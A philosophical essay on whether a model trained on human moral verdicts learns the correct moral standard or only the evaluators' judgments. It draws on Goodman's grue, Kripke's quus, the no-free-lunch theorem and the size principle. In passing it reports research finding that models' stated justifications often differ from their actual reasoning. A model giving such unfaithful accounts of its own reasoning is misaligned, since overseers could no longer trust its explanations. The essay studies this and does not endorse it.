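# Which Moral Function Has a Trained Model Learned? Grue, Quus and the Underdetermination of Moral Learning

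## Two functions that fit the same moral verdicts

When people teach an artificial system morality by example, the examples may not determine what it learns. This problem is called the underdetermination of moral learning. A developer gives the system many situations, each with people's verdict on it, and adjusts the system until its outputs match those verdicts. If the people judged well, the system may have learned to pick out what is wrong, or it may have learned to pick out what those people would call wrong. The two differ only in situations that the people would misjudge, and the examples may include none of these.

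The problem is a version of an older, more general question in philosophy about how a finite set of examples can favour one rule over the many others that fit it. It has become a practical problem because people now ask large language models (programs that learn to produce text from very large bodies of writing) for moral advice, and developers let these models act in situations that nobody has judged beforehand.

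### Training on labelled cases

A machine-learning model is a program whose outputs depend on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. A developer can train it on a set of cases, each labelled with the output the model should give. For each case, a training program measures how far the model's output is from the label and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, most outputs match the labels. This procedure does not directly constrain the model's outputs for cases outside the training set. Those outputs depend on which parameters the training happened to reach, and researchers say that a model generalizes when it does well on such cases.

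Researchers usually measure generalization by holding back some labelled cases from training and testing the model on them afterwards. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) did this with Delphi, the moral-judgment model they present in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*. They trained an existing language model on 1.7 million judgments that crowdworkers had made about everyday situations. On held-back examples from the same collection, Delphi's output matched the crowdworkers' judgment 92.8% of the time, against 60.2% for GPT-3, a general language model of the period. Jiang and colleagues accordingly describe Delphi as "taught to make predictions about people's ethical judgments".

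Held-back examples are new to the model, but they come from the same source as the training examples and tend to resemble them. Cases that differ systematically from the training cases are a harder test. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to the Delphi work, objected that the method needs the sampled situations to represent all the situations that call for moral judgment, and that it is unclear how anyone could establish this. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) found that even slight rewording of 30 moral scenarios from earlier research made language models' ratings resemble human ratings significantly less, though the size of the drop varied by model.

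### The moral standard and the evaluators' function

A function assigns exactly one output to every input in some set. Its extension is the full list of those inputs with their outputs, whatever procedure computes it. For example, multiplying a number by two and adding it to itself are different procedures that give the same extension.

The moral standard, M, maps each case to the correct moral verdict. The evaluators' function, H, maps each case to the verdict that the people who supply the training feedback would give, even if they never see the case. The tracking hypothesis is that a trained model computes M, or something close to it, even where M and H differ. The mirror hypothesis is that the model computes H, even in those cases. Both could be false, since a model may compute some third function.

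A case is settled when people take its correct verdict as known and M and H agree on it. In practice, training sets also contain mistakes. When evaluators mislabel a case, H fits the label and M does not, which would give a learner a direct reason to favour H. The situation is more puzzling when every label is correct, because the labels then give no reason to favour either M or H.

Defining M doesn't require a particular view of what makes a moral verdict correct. A realist may say that a correct verdict matches facts independent of anyone's opinion, a constructivist that it follows from principles people would accept under fair conditions, and a relativist that it fits the standards of a community. Each can use M as long as their view allows the evaluators to get a verdict wrong. Nearly every view does, including those that ground morality in human attitudes, since people are sometimes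 misinformed, tired or prejudiced. But someone who thought an act is wrong simply because these evaluators would call it wrong would regard M and H as the same function, so for them there would be no question of which one a model had learned.

A different worry is that M may not exist for most of the cases that matter. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) that reasonable people can disagree about most moral problems above a certain level of complexity, and that moral ground truth is therefore generally unattainable outside extreme cases. If they are right, M has gaps, or returns "permissible" for several incompatible options. But the problem still arises if, in some cases, one verdict is plainly correct and the evaluators would miss it. Snoswell and colleagues allow for such cases, because they also want models to avoid verdicts outside the range of reasonable disagreement.

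### An example with five features

Suppose a case consists of five yes/no features: whether the act causes harm, whether the affected person consents, whether the act involves deception, whether it benefits others, and whether the affected person is of a kind familiar to the evaluators. There are 2^5 = 32 possible cases. M returns "wrong" exactly when there is harm without consent. H returns the same verdicts as M when the affected person is of a familiar kind, and "not wrong" otherwise. The evaluators have labelled only the 16 cases where the affected person is of a familiar kind, which are the settled cases in this example.

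| Cases | Number | M | H | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar victim, harm without consent | 4 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Familiar victim, all other cases | 12 | not wrong | not wrong | not wrong |
| Unfamiliar victim, harm without consent | 4 | wrong | not wrong | none |
| Unfamiliar victim, all other cases | 12 | not wrong | not wrong | none |

M and H agree on all 16 labelled cases and differ on 4 of the other 16. A function that fits the labels can return either verdict on each of the 16 unlabelled cases, so 2^16 = 65,536 functions fit, including M and H. For any unlabelled case, half of these functions return "wrong" and half return "not wrong", so counting them does not favour either verdict. Something other than the labels has to favour some of these functions over the rest, and machine-learning researchers call this the learner's inductive bias.

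Testing a model on held-out labelled cases, as in the Delphi work, would not show whether it had learned M or H. If a developer trained on 12 of the 16 familiar cases and tested on the other 4, a model that computes M and a model that computes H would both score 100%. Labels on the 12 unfamiliar cases where M and H agree would cut the candidate functions from 65,536 to 16, but M and H would both remain. Only a label on one of the 4 disputed cases would separate them. If the same evaluators supplied that label, however, they would write "not wrong", which would rule out M.

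The example assumes that the model computes a single function of the case, and real models can violate this assumption. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) ran nine leading models through three simulated workplace dilemmas, in five paraphrases that kept every morally relevant feature the same. Paraphrasing alone changed how often a model chose a given action by up to 99 percentage points. A shift that large was not typical, but no model behaved coherently across all three dilemmas. A model whose verdict flips with the wording computes a function of the wording, and neither the mirror hypothesis nor the tracking hypothesis fits it well. Both hypotheses are best read as claims about models whose verdicts are at least roughly stable under rewording.

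### Finding out, and what there is to find

The function a model has learned raises two questions. The epistemic question is how anyone could find out which function it is. The constitutive question is what fact, if any, makes it true that the model has learned that function and not another.

With 32 cases, we can answer the epistemic question by running the model on all of them and recording the outputs. The constitutive question then looks trivial too, since the list of outputs is the obvious candidate for the fact. Neither answer carries over to a real model. Nobody can run a language model on every situation that someone might describe to it, so most of the list would be missing. Models also malfunction. If a model returns "wrong" on three of the disputed cases and "not wrong" on the fourth, it could be computing M with one error or computing a different function with none. The outputs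 alone don't show whether the fourth is an error, and calling it one assumes that the model was computing M.

The questions can therefore have different answers. A model might have learned a particular function even though no available test reveals which one. In some cases there might be no fact about which function it has learned, and then better tests would not help. Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the invented predicate "grue" bears first on the epistemic question, and the "quus" puzzle, which Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein, bears on the constitutive one.

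### The facsimile problem

In February 2026, Haas and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind and several universities, described a related problem in a *Nature* roadmap for testing moral competence in language models. According to UAB Reporter (2026), they distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, said that it is possible to perform well without understanding.

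Haas and colleagues call the main obstacle to testing for competence the facsimile problem. According to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026), the problem is that nothing in a language model's architecture guarantees that the process behind a moral output is structured like the reasoning the output appears to show. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes it more simply as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data.

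This problem concerns how a model reaches its verdicts, whereas the choice between M and H concerns which verdicts it reaches. Either problem can arise without the other. A model that looks up the correct verdict for each of the 32 cases in a stored table computes M, so the tracking hypothesis is true of it, but it does no moral reasoning. The evaluators compute H because they have a blind spot for unfamiliar victims. Yet they think about harm and consent and care about the answer, so it would be odd to call their reasoning a facsimile. A model could reason as they do and inherit the blind spot. Both problems arise in a model that merely predicts what the evaluators would say, because it uses the wrong process and computes H instead of M.

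Good verdicts on familiar cases do not solve any of these problems. Haas and colleagues therefore recommend testing models on questions they have not seen before. They also want testers to vary both morally relevant and morally irrelevant details of each question, and to check that the verdict changes only with the relevant ones. In the five-feature example, this would detect a model that computes H, provided the tester had listed familiarity as an irrelevant detail. In a case of harm without consent, switching the victim from familiar to unfamiliar would change the model's verdict from "wrong" to "not wrong". A tester who shared the evaluators' blind spot would not have listed familiarity as irrelevant, and would score the change as moral sensitivity.

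Asking the model for its reasons has a similar problem. Henselmans and colleagues had nine models defend their verdicts on 200 ambiguous dilemmas against critical questions. The models mostly defended themselves well, but wherever comparison was possible, a model's stated justification used a different type of argument from its prior reasoning on at least 20% of the dilemmas. The justification is therefore an unreliable guide to how the model reached its verdict. A sound defence is also weak evidence about the extension of the model's moral function, since people with a blind spot can defend their verdicts fluently too.

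### Predicting verdicts and reasoning about them

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the difference between M and H. It argues that existing evaluations conflate predicting human moral judgments with sound moral reasoning. By analogy, a system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would reproduce common errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and nobody would credit it with mathematical competence. The paper places Delphi in this category, as a good model of common moral intuitions.

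The analogy holds for extension, since the predictor and a competent calculator give different answers wherever people tend to go wrong. But the difference may be harder to detect in ethics. Anyone can expose the predictor by asking it to divide 6 by one half, because arithmetic can be checked without relying on what most people believe. Whether ethics has a similar check is disputed, and most evaluations don't use one. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that all but one tested verdicts, and that 52 compared the verdicts with some reference standard, ranging from crowdworkers' annotations to expert judgments. None investigated whether a model's justifications were the actual grounds of its verdicts. The mirror hypothesis predicts a high score on this kind of test, and so does the tracking hypothesis wherever the reference standard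 is right.

Kilov and colleagues tried to do better by testing the parts of moral reasoning separately. In one experiment, 590 people compared answers from six language models with answers from ordinary people on 12 published scenarios, and no model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of five dimensions. In a second experiment, with 12 new scenarios that hid the relevant features among irrelevant detail, three of the six models did significantly worse than ordinary people at identifying what mattered morally. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with an estimated chance of about 41% that an assessor would prefer its answer to the human one. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are dated. The experiments also measured moral skill by the preferences of human assessors, so a model would get no credit for raising a consideration that all the assessors overlooked, and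 this limitation would remain if newer models were tested.

A later study, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026), is more favourable to the models. Zhu and Lazar asked models to list the points that a good analysis of a dilemma should cover, as philosophers had done for an earlier benchmark. On 100 dilemmas, the lists from three leading models captured 83.6–89.0% of the content of the philosophers' lists, while the same models' open-ended answers had scored only 68.2–71.9% against them. The low scores on the original benchmark were therefore due in good part to how it posed the question. In a further comparison of 11 models, points that appeared only in the models' lists outnumbered those found only in the philosophers' lists by 2.26 to 1. A model that tracks M might well produce such a surplus, but so might one that mirrors a much larger group of people than the philosophers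 who wrote the lists.

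## Grue: which predicate to project from past moral cases

In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that even observations of coloured stones fit more than one generalization. Suppose that people have examined many emeralds before some time t and found all of them green. *Induction With and Without Natural Properties* (Thorn and Schurz, 2024) defines Goodman's invented predicate "grue" as true of an object if and only if it is green and someone examined it before t, or it is blue and nobody examined it before t. A stone does not have to change colour at t to be grue.

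Every emerald in the sample is green and was examined before t, so each is also grue. The emeralds are therefore instances of two generalizations, "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Anyone who expects a pattern in a sample to continue outside it should expect the next emerald after t to be green, but also to be grue, which for a stone not examined before t means blue. Examining more emeralds before t would not favor either generalization, since each emerald would be an instance of both.

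A predicate is projectible if its observed instances support predictions about new ones. "Green" seems projectible and "grue" does not, and Goodman's riddle is to explain why.

### Hume's riddle and Goodman's

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that past regularities do not by themselves justify any prediction about the future. Goodman thought that this problem had no answer and needed none. He compared prediction with deduction (Speaks 2006, *Goodman’s new riddle of induction*). People justify a deduction by showing that it follows the rules of logic, and they justify the rules by showing that they fit the deductions people accept. Goodman thought that this circle was harmless and that predictions could be justified in the same way.

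Nobody has written down the rules of prediction as logicians have written down the rules of deduction. The obvious first rule, that a generalization gains support from its instances, fails for "grue". Adding that nature is uniform doesn't help, because a world in which all emeralds are grue is also uniform to anyone who describes it using "grue".

Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman’s new riddle of induction*, separates Hume's old riddle of induction from Goodman's new one by their aims. The old riddle is to justify choosing a hypothesis by its likely future success, while the new one is to describe the assumptions behind the choices people actually make. In moral learning, Hume's problem is whether any pattern in past verdicts gives a reason to expect a particular verdict on a new case. Goodman's problem arises even for someone who is sure that some pattern will continue,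 because they still have to decide which one.

### Symmetry and entrenchment

Goodman answered the objection that the definition of "grue" mentions a time by defining a companion predicate, "bleen": an object is bleen if and only if it is blue and someone examined it before t, or it is green and nobody did. An object is then green if and only if it is grue and someone examined it before t, or it is bleen and nobody did. For a person who had learned "grue" and "bleen" first, "green" would be the predicate whose definition mentions a time. The form of the definitions therefore gives no reason to prefer "green" and "blue" to "grue" and "bleen", or the reverse.

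Goodman's own answer was to project the better entrenched predicate, meaning the one people have used more often in past predictions. People have used "green" in a great many predictions and have hardly ever used "grue", so "green" is the one to project when the two lead to conflicting predictions. The symmetry argument does not undermine this answer, because entrenchment depends on what people have actually said, not on how one predicate translates into another.

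The main objection is that a record of use is not evidence, because it shows only which word people preferred. Whenever someone before t correctly predicted that a stone would be green, a prediction that it would be grue would also have been correct. Goodman could reply that he wanted to describe good predictive practice and had given up on justifying it. In a revised version of the same paper, Scorzato grants that an accurate description would have been enough, but argues that Goodman's is inaccurate. Scientists will give up a long-established theory that has needed many ad hoc corrections for a new one that is simple and accurate, whereas entrenchment would favour the old theory. It is also unclear how to count past uses. Someone can repeat a home experiment thousands of times a day, and it would be odd if those repetitions outweighed a CERN experiment that took twenty years to prepare.

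### The no-free-lunch theorem

Learning theory has a counterpart to the riddle that does not depend on words. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and a learner has seen the correct outputs for m of the inputs. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, note that k^(n−m) functions fit the data, and that for any unseen input, exactly k^(n−m−1) of them give each possible output. In the five-feature example, n is 32, k is 2 and m is 16, which gives 65,536 functions.

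The no-free-lunch theorem turns this count into a comparison between learners. The four disputed cases, in which an unfamiliar victim suffers harm without consent, can be labelled in 2^4 = 16 ways. A learner that has picked M labels all four "wrong", and a learner that has picked H labels all four "not wrong". Each learner's answers match all four labels under 1 of the 16 labellings, three under 4, two under 6, one under 4 and none under 1. The same is true of a learner that picks any other function, so every learner's accuracy averages 50% over the 16 labellings.

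The computer scientist David Wolpert, who proved the original no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) rejects that interpretation. The average gives equal weight to every possible labelling, which amounts to assuming that an unseen case remains a fifty-fifty guess however many examples the learner has seen. Sterkenburg and Grünwald find no good argument for this assumption, which rules out learning from the start. They defend the weaker claim that any learner working from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well. Such a learner needs an inductive bias, and no bias suits every situation.

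The theorem does not show that M and H are equally good guesses, or that nobody could have a reason to prefer one. It also does not show which bias a particular network has.

Ebtekar and colleagues extend the count to a series of problems, which bears on entrenchment. Suppose a learner has found the right function for each problem so far. If every possible series is still open, those successes leave every function equally common among the candidates for the next problem. Past experience therefore cannot be the ultimate source of an inductive bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's complaint about equal weights applies here too, but only to someone who concludes that track records are worthless. A track record can still help a learner that already has some bias about how past problems resemble future ones.

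### The moral version

It is easy to construct a moral version of "grue". Let an act be "grong" if it is wrong and the evaluators judged it before t, or if it is not wrong and they did not judge it before t. Every act that they have correctly labelled wrong so far is also grong. A model that projected "grong" would begin to condemn innocent acts at t, but hardly anyone worries that this will happen.

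The mirror hypothesis needs only an ordinary predicate, "disapproved of by the evaluators", which applies to an act if they would call it wrong when asked. In the settled cases it applies to exactly the acts that are wrong, so the labels alone give a learner no more reason to project "wrong" than to project "disapproved of by the evaluators". A learner with other information or a suitable inductive bias may still favour one predicate, just as people favour "green" over "grue".

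### Why disapproval is unlike grue

"Grue" looks contrived. Its definition contains an arbitrary date, people had no use for it before Goodman, and a stone's being grue doesn't explain how it looks. None of this is true of disapproval. Children and employees predict other people's disapproval every day without referring to any special date. The evaluators' disapproval also caused the labels. An evaluator who disapproved of an act would have written "wrong" even if the act had been permissible.

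This matters because most replies to Goodman look for a defect in "grue" that "green" lacks. Thorn and Schurz review three of them. Rudolf Carnap and Richard Swinburne gave priority to qualitative predicates, which a person can apply without knowing how an object is related to a particular thing, time or place. Thorn and Schurz object that this also rules out sound inferences, such as using a random sample to estimate how many members of a group were born in France. The reply would seem to favour M over a mirror hypothesis stated as "disapproved of by these evaluators", which refers to particular people. But the mirror hypothesis can also be stated qualitatively, as "disapproved of by people who overlook unfamiliar victims", which picks out the same acts in the five-feature example.

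Frank Jackson proposed that a property is projectible only if the sampled objects would still have had it outside the sample. If nobody had examined a green emerald, it would still have been green, but it would not have been grue. The evaluators' disapproval also passes this test, since they would have disapproved of an act even if the developer had left it out of the training set.

Wolfgang Freitag argues that "grue" can't be projected because people's evidence for it depends on something they must know first. They know that the emeralds in the sample are grue only because they know that someone examined them before t, which is true of everything in the sample and nothing outside it. No such dependence arises for the evidence that evaluators disapprove of an act, because that evidence is simply the label they gave it.

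Thorn and Schurz ask which predicates would give reliable predictions when the sample is random and the objects' own properties do not depend on which objects are sampled. "Green" is reliable under these conditions, but "grue" is not. Wrongness and disapproval both meet the second condition, since neither changes with the cases a developer selects, but random sampling would help H. If the evaluators labelled 16 of the 32 cases at random, the sample would have only about a 5% chance of missing all four disputed cases. Otherwise it would include at least one disputed case labelled "not wrong", and a learner that fitted every label would have to reject M.

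### What a defender of tracking can answer

These failures make the mirror hypothesis a serious possibility, but they do not show that it is true. A defender of tracking can reply that, in the settled cases, the evaluators disapprove because someone suffers harm without consenting to it, so the features that make the act wrong also help to cause the label. Similarly, a camera's response to light is the nearest cause of the colours in a photograph of an emerald, yet someone who studies many such photographs normally concludes that emeralds are green, not just that emeralds make this camera record green. A property can therefore be the nearest cause of the data without being the right one to project.

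An example that Thorn and Schurz use against Freitag supports the same point. Tamara has a sensor that detects only whether things are grue. She tests some emeralds, finds they are all grue, then learns the date and works out that they are all green. Under Freitag's rule, she should project "grue", because she inferred the greenness from the date, but Thorn and Schurz think she should clearly project "green". Similarly, a learner that can detect wrongness only through other people's disapproval might still do better to project wrongness. However, Tamara already knows what green is and how her sensor's readings relate to it. A model trained only on labels has no comparable knowledge of wrongness, though one trained on a lot of human writing may have some, since people often write about verdicts that turned out to be mistaken.

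The defender can also appeal to simplicity, since in the five-feature example M depends only on harm and consent, while H also depends on familiarity. But Goodman's symmetry argument applies here too. A community might have a single basic word for harming one of its own members without consent, and need a longer expression to cover outsiders as well. In that community's language, H would be the simpler function. Real communities have drawn their moral rules in this way. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites an anthropologist's report that the Mbuti of central Africa thought it wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from villagers. The defender therefore needs a way to rank functions that does not depend on vocabulary, either through David Lewis's idea that some properties are objectively more natural than others or through a better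 measure of simplicity.

Scorzato's 2025 paper proposes such a measure. It starts from a general form of the symmetry problem, in which someone can always invent a symbol, Ξ, to stand for all of a theory's assumptions and then write the whole theory as Ξ = 0. If simplicity is measured by length, every theory can then be equally simple. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function in a fixed programming language, has a related weakness, because for any given function one can choose a language in which that program is short. Conversely, Ebtekar and colleagues observe that any set of starting preferences can be described as a preference for simplicity.

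Scorzato's remedy is to limit the permitted languages by what people can measure. The epistemic complexity of a theory T is the length of its assumptions P in the shortest equivalent formulation:

C(T) = min length[P(T′)], over all formulations T′ equivalent to T.

Scorzato counts two formulations as equivalent only if they have the same logical structure and anything measurable in one is measurable in the other, with the same result and precision. Scorzato also requires that a single direct measurement give one central value within a convex region of error, meaning a region that contains every point between any two of its points. This rules out a single thermometer reading of "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1 degrees", which nobody reports.

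"Grue" fails this requirement. Suppose someone first examines an emerald very close to t, with a slightly uncertain clock. The result is one connected region when described by colour and time, namely green at about t. The region splits when described by grue and bleen, because the stone is grue if the examination came before t and bleen if it came after. So grue cannot be measured directly with the precision available for colour. A theory about grue must include colour and time among its basic measurements and then define grue from them, which makes it longer than the theory about green.

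This is a plausible way to break the tie between green and grue, but for moral learning the answer depends on what the learner can measure directly. If it can measure all five features, M is simpler because it needs fewer of them. If it can observe only acts and people's verdicts on them, it can measure disapproval by asking the evaluators, but nobody has an instrument that measures wrongness. The same simplicity measure might then favour H.

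Scorzato's aim is also limited to the new riddle. Scorzato tests the measure by whether it matches theory choices on which scientists broadly agree, and does not argue that simpler theories are more likely to succeed. Disputed moral cases often lack such agreement. Even if M were simpler by this measure, it would still be an empirical question whether training makes networks prefer functions that are simple in the same sense.

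### The size principle

M is simpler than H in the example because it ignores familiarity, but it therefore covers more acts, which can count against it. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) argues that people learn some moral distinctions through the size principle, which psychologists had already used to explain how people learn words. Under this principle, when several hypotheses fit the examples, the one that covers the fewest possibilities gains the most support.

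*Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) illustrates the principle with dice. A friend who owns dice with 6 to 10 sides picks one at random and rolls it 12 times, and every roll is below 6. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but the six-sided die is the most probable. The exact sequence has probability (1/6)^12 with that die and (1/10)^12 with the ten-sided one, a ratio of about 459 to 1. Nichols applies the same reasoning to children, who mostly hear about things they should not do and seldom about things they should not allow. These examples therefore favour a rule against breaking promises over a wider rule that also requires people to prevent others from breaking theirs.

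If n examples are drawn independently and at random from the cases that a hypothesis h covers, their likelihood is (1/size(h))^n. In the five-feature example, M classes 8 cases as wrong and H classes 4. Suppose the learner sees five examples of wrong acts, possibly with repeats, all involving familiar victims, and assumes they were drawn at random from all wrong acts. Each example has probability 1/8 under M and 1/4 under H, so the five together favour H by 2^5 = 32 to 1. A learner that began with no preference between M and H would end up about 97% confident in H, although every label it saw was correct.

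This result depends on the sampling assumption. If the learner knows that the developer included only familiar victims, then only 4 wrong acts could have appeared under M as well. Each example then has probability 1/4 under both hypotheses, and H's advantage disappears. Examples of permissible acts can also reduce that advantage. M classes 24 cases as not wrong and H classes 28, so each random draw from the permissible acts favours M by 28 to 24, and 23 such draws would cancel H's 32 to 1 advantage.

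For the same reason, the size principle may not apply to a network that learns only to give the right label for each case it receives. M and H both assign the observed label to every training case with certainty, and training doesn't require the network to model why the developer chose those cases. By contrast, a language model that learns to predict whole texts also learns which wrongs people tend to write about. If people seldom mention unfamiliar victims, that could count as evidence for H.

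The principle does not always favour the evaluators' function. H is the narrower hypothesis here because the evaluators overlook some wrongs. If they instead condemned harmless acts they found disgusting, H would cover more acts than M, and the same calculation would favour M.

Partington and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. They showed 480 adults an island with two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks. Some members of both groups shared a feature, such as wearing a ribbon. The participants saw four ribbon-wearers from one group and learned that each was breaking a rule. They then judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking it too. A learner that followed the formula with no initial preference would extend the rule to the other group 0.1% of the time when the sampled group made up 20% of the islanders, 6% when it made up 50%, and 29% when it made up 80%.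 The adults extended it 28%, 39% and 48% of the time.

The adults responded to group size in the expected direction, but they favoured inclusive rules much more than the formula predicts. Partington and colleagues attribute this to a prior preference for inclusive rules. But a fixed preference does not fit the numbers well. If the adults' answers reflected their confidence, the initial odds in favour of an inclusive rule would have to be about 240 to 1 when the group was 20% of the population, but only about 2 to 1 when it was 80%. People seem to give group size less weight than the formula requires. A second study tested 120 children. Those aged 7 and 8 were also more likely to infer a narrow rule from the smaller group, whereas those aged 5 and 6 mostly judged that the rule applied to everyone, whatever the group's size.

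A learner's earlier rules may explain some of these preferences. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, discuss the finding that, after a single example of someone intentionally causing an outcome, people inferred a rule against causing it but not one against allowing it. They suggest that people have formed what Goodman called an overhypothesis, a general belief about what rules are like, because most of the rules they already know concern what people do. This resembles entrenchment, since past learning affects how people interpret new examples. In the moral version, a learner whose earlier rules mostly protected everyone would lean towards M, and one whose earlier rules mostly protected insiders would lean towards H.

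Nichols regards learning by the size principle as rational, but it need not lead to M. May objects that the learner's evidence is mainly what parents or society treat as a violation, which is not always a good guide to ethics. May thinks adults also correct their morality by noticing inconsistencies. For example, many Americans changed their view of gay people after someone they already loved and respected came out. Someone in the five-feature world could make a similar correction by asking why familiarity should matter when harm and consent are the same. But the labels would not prompt this question, because every labelled case has a familiar victim.

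## Quus: whether any fact fixes the rule a learner follows

Goodman's riddle assumes that a learner has projected a particular predicate. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke presented an argument that there may be no fact about which predicate that is. He drew the argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings but did not endorse it. His main example is the word "plus", but the argument applies to any word, including "wrong".

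Suppose that a person has done many additions, all with numbers below 57. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" they have always meant another function, quus:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every answer the person has given so far is correct for both functions. If they meant quus, they should now answer 5 to keep using the word as they did before.

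The sceptic accepts that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes this arithmetical sense of "correct" from a metalinguistic one, in which 125 is correct only if it fits what the person meant by "plus". The dispute is about the metalinguistic sense. This focus on meaning also distinguishes quus from grue. Anyone who examines a new emerald after t will learn whether it is green or blue, but hearing the person's answer doesn't reveal what they meant, because someone who meant quus could say "125" by mistake.

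### The argument and its two conditions

Miller, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning*, reduces the argument to two premises and a conclusion. With Kripke's conditions on an acceptable answer written in as a separate premise, it runs as follows:

1. If a person means addition by "plus", some fact about their mental life, dispositions or social history makes this true.
2. To make it true, the fact must pick out addition from among all the functions that differ from it somewhere, and it must determine which answers are correct.
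3. No fact of these kinds does both.
4. Therefore, the person does not mean addition by "plus".

The sceptic begins by questioning what the person meant in the past, because the two of them could not hold the conversation without trusting their present words. But the same argument will apply to their present meanings once those are past, and it works for any other word as well as for "plus". It therefore implies that nobody means anything by any word, a conclusion Kripke called "insane and intolerable".

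The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) calls the two requirements in premise 2 the extensionality condition and the normativity condition. Under the extensionality condition, the fact must settle how the word correctly applies in every case. For "green", it must select the green things and not the grue ones. Philosophers disagree more about the normativity condition. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, takes it to be the familiar point that meaningful words have conditions of correct use, so that anyone who knew the fact could read off which uses are correct. Others take it to mean that speakers are obliged to use words in certain ways, and many philosophers deny that meaning creates obligations. The argument needs only Boghossian's version.

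Kripke defends premise 3 by elimination. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts ten candidate facts:

- The person's past answers fit addition and quus equally well.
- Instructions that they once gave themselves, such as to count two heaps of marbles and then count them together, contain words like "count", and the sceptic can ask what those meant.
- Mathematical laws that hold for addition but not for quus contain other symbols that are open to the same question.
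- A mental image, such as a patch of green, does not determine which new objects it applies to.
- Dispositions to answer are finite and include dispositions to make mistakes.
- A machine that embodies addition is finite too, and it can break down.
- Simplicity may help someone choose between hypotheses about what the person meant, but it is not the fact that would make one of them true.
- A special feeling of meaning plus would not tell the person what to answer.
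- An abstract meaning, which the logician Gottlob Frege called a sense, does determine the right answers, but something about the person must still connect them to that sense and not to another.
- A primitive state of meaning addition, which consists in nothing else, would be mysterious, because a finite mind would have to hold the answers to indefinitely many questions.

Several of these fail for the same reason. Each gives the person something to consult, such as an instruction or an image, and the sceptic asks what makes one interpretation of it correct. A further instruction about how to interpret the first would raise the same question.

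### Missing facts or missing evidence

Most philosophers read the sceptic's argument as a negative answer to the constitutive question, rather than a doubt about evidence, because of how much the sceptic concedes. The sceptic keeps asking the person to justify their answer, but lets them consult every fact about their past behaviour, mind and body, and grants them perfect memory. Boghossian points out that an ordinary sceptic about knowledge would never allow this, because that kind of scepticism depends on the limits of what people can find out. If someone with access to all the facts still can't show that they meant plus, the problem is not missing evidence. Kripke makes the same point by saying that even an omniscient God could not know which function the person meant.

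Hannah Ginsborg disagrees, and in *Putting Wittgenstein Back into Kripkenstein* (2024) defends an epistemological reading as closer to Wittgenstein. Miller sets out Ginsborg's version, which still concludes that meaning is absent but argues from what the person can know. No evidence the person could obtain would justify the claim that they meant addition and not quus. So they do not know that they meant addition, and therefore do not know that they ought to answer 125 to accord with their earlier uses of "plus". But a person can mean something by a word only if they know how they ought to use it to accord with their earlier uses. So the person means nothing by "plus".

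Ginsborg objects that the usual reading of Kripke makes the sceptic too easy to answer, since anyone can reply that facts about meaning are primitive. Miller answers that anyone who gives this reply has more to explain than it seems. People normally know what they mean without working it out, yet their later behaviour can show that they were wrong. Someone who claims to mean addition and then confidently answers "5" whenever the numbers are large did not mean addition, much as someone who runs at the first sight of the enemy was not brave. People have no special authority about their own courage, so a defender of primitive meaning has to explain why they have it about what they mean. Miller seems right that this needs explaining, but the point applies to only one reply to the sceptic and does not show which reading Kripke intended.

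It matters less who is right about a neural network. A network that only labels cases has no memory of its earlier labels, so by Ginsborg's last premise it means nothing by "wrong", and the sceptic doesn't need the quus example to show this. We would still have to ask which verdicts the network will return.

The word "constitutive" can also mislead here. In *Rails Invisibly Laid to Infinity*, Dodd (2023) reserves it for the question of what determines a rule's own standard of correctness. Dodd calls Kripke's question about which rule someone is following the relevance question. In the moral case, the constitutive question is what makes M return "wrong" for a new case. Realists, constructivists and relativists answer it differently, but none of their answers shows that a particular model has learned M.

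### The argument applied to a trained model

In the five-feature example, H is related to M much as quus is related to plus. They agree on the labelled cases, and H returns "not wrong" for every unfamiliar victim just as quus returns 5 for large numbers. The sceptic's argument can therefore be restated:

1. If a model follows M when it outputs "wrong", some fact about its training, its weights (the learned parameters), the outputs it would give or people's dealings with it makes this true.
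2. To make it true, the fact must pick out M from among all the functions that differ from it somewhere, and it must determine which of the model's outputs are correct.
3. No fact of these kinds does both.
4. Therefore, the model does not follow M.

Swapping M and H in the sceptic's argument gives an equally good argument that the model does not follow H. So however strong the sceptic's argument is, it does not support the mirror hypothesis over the tracking hypothesis.

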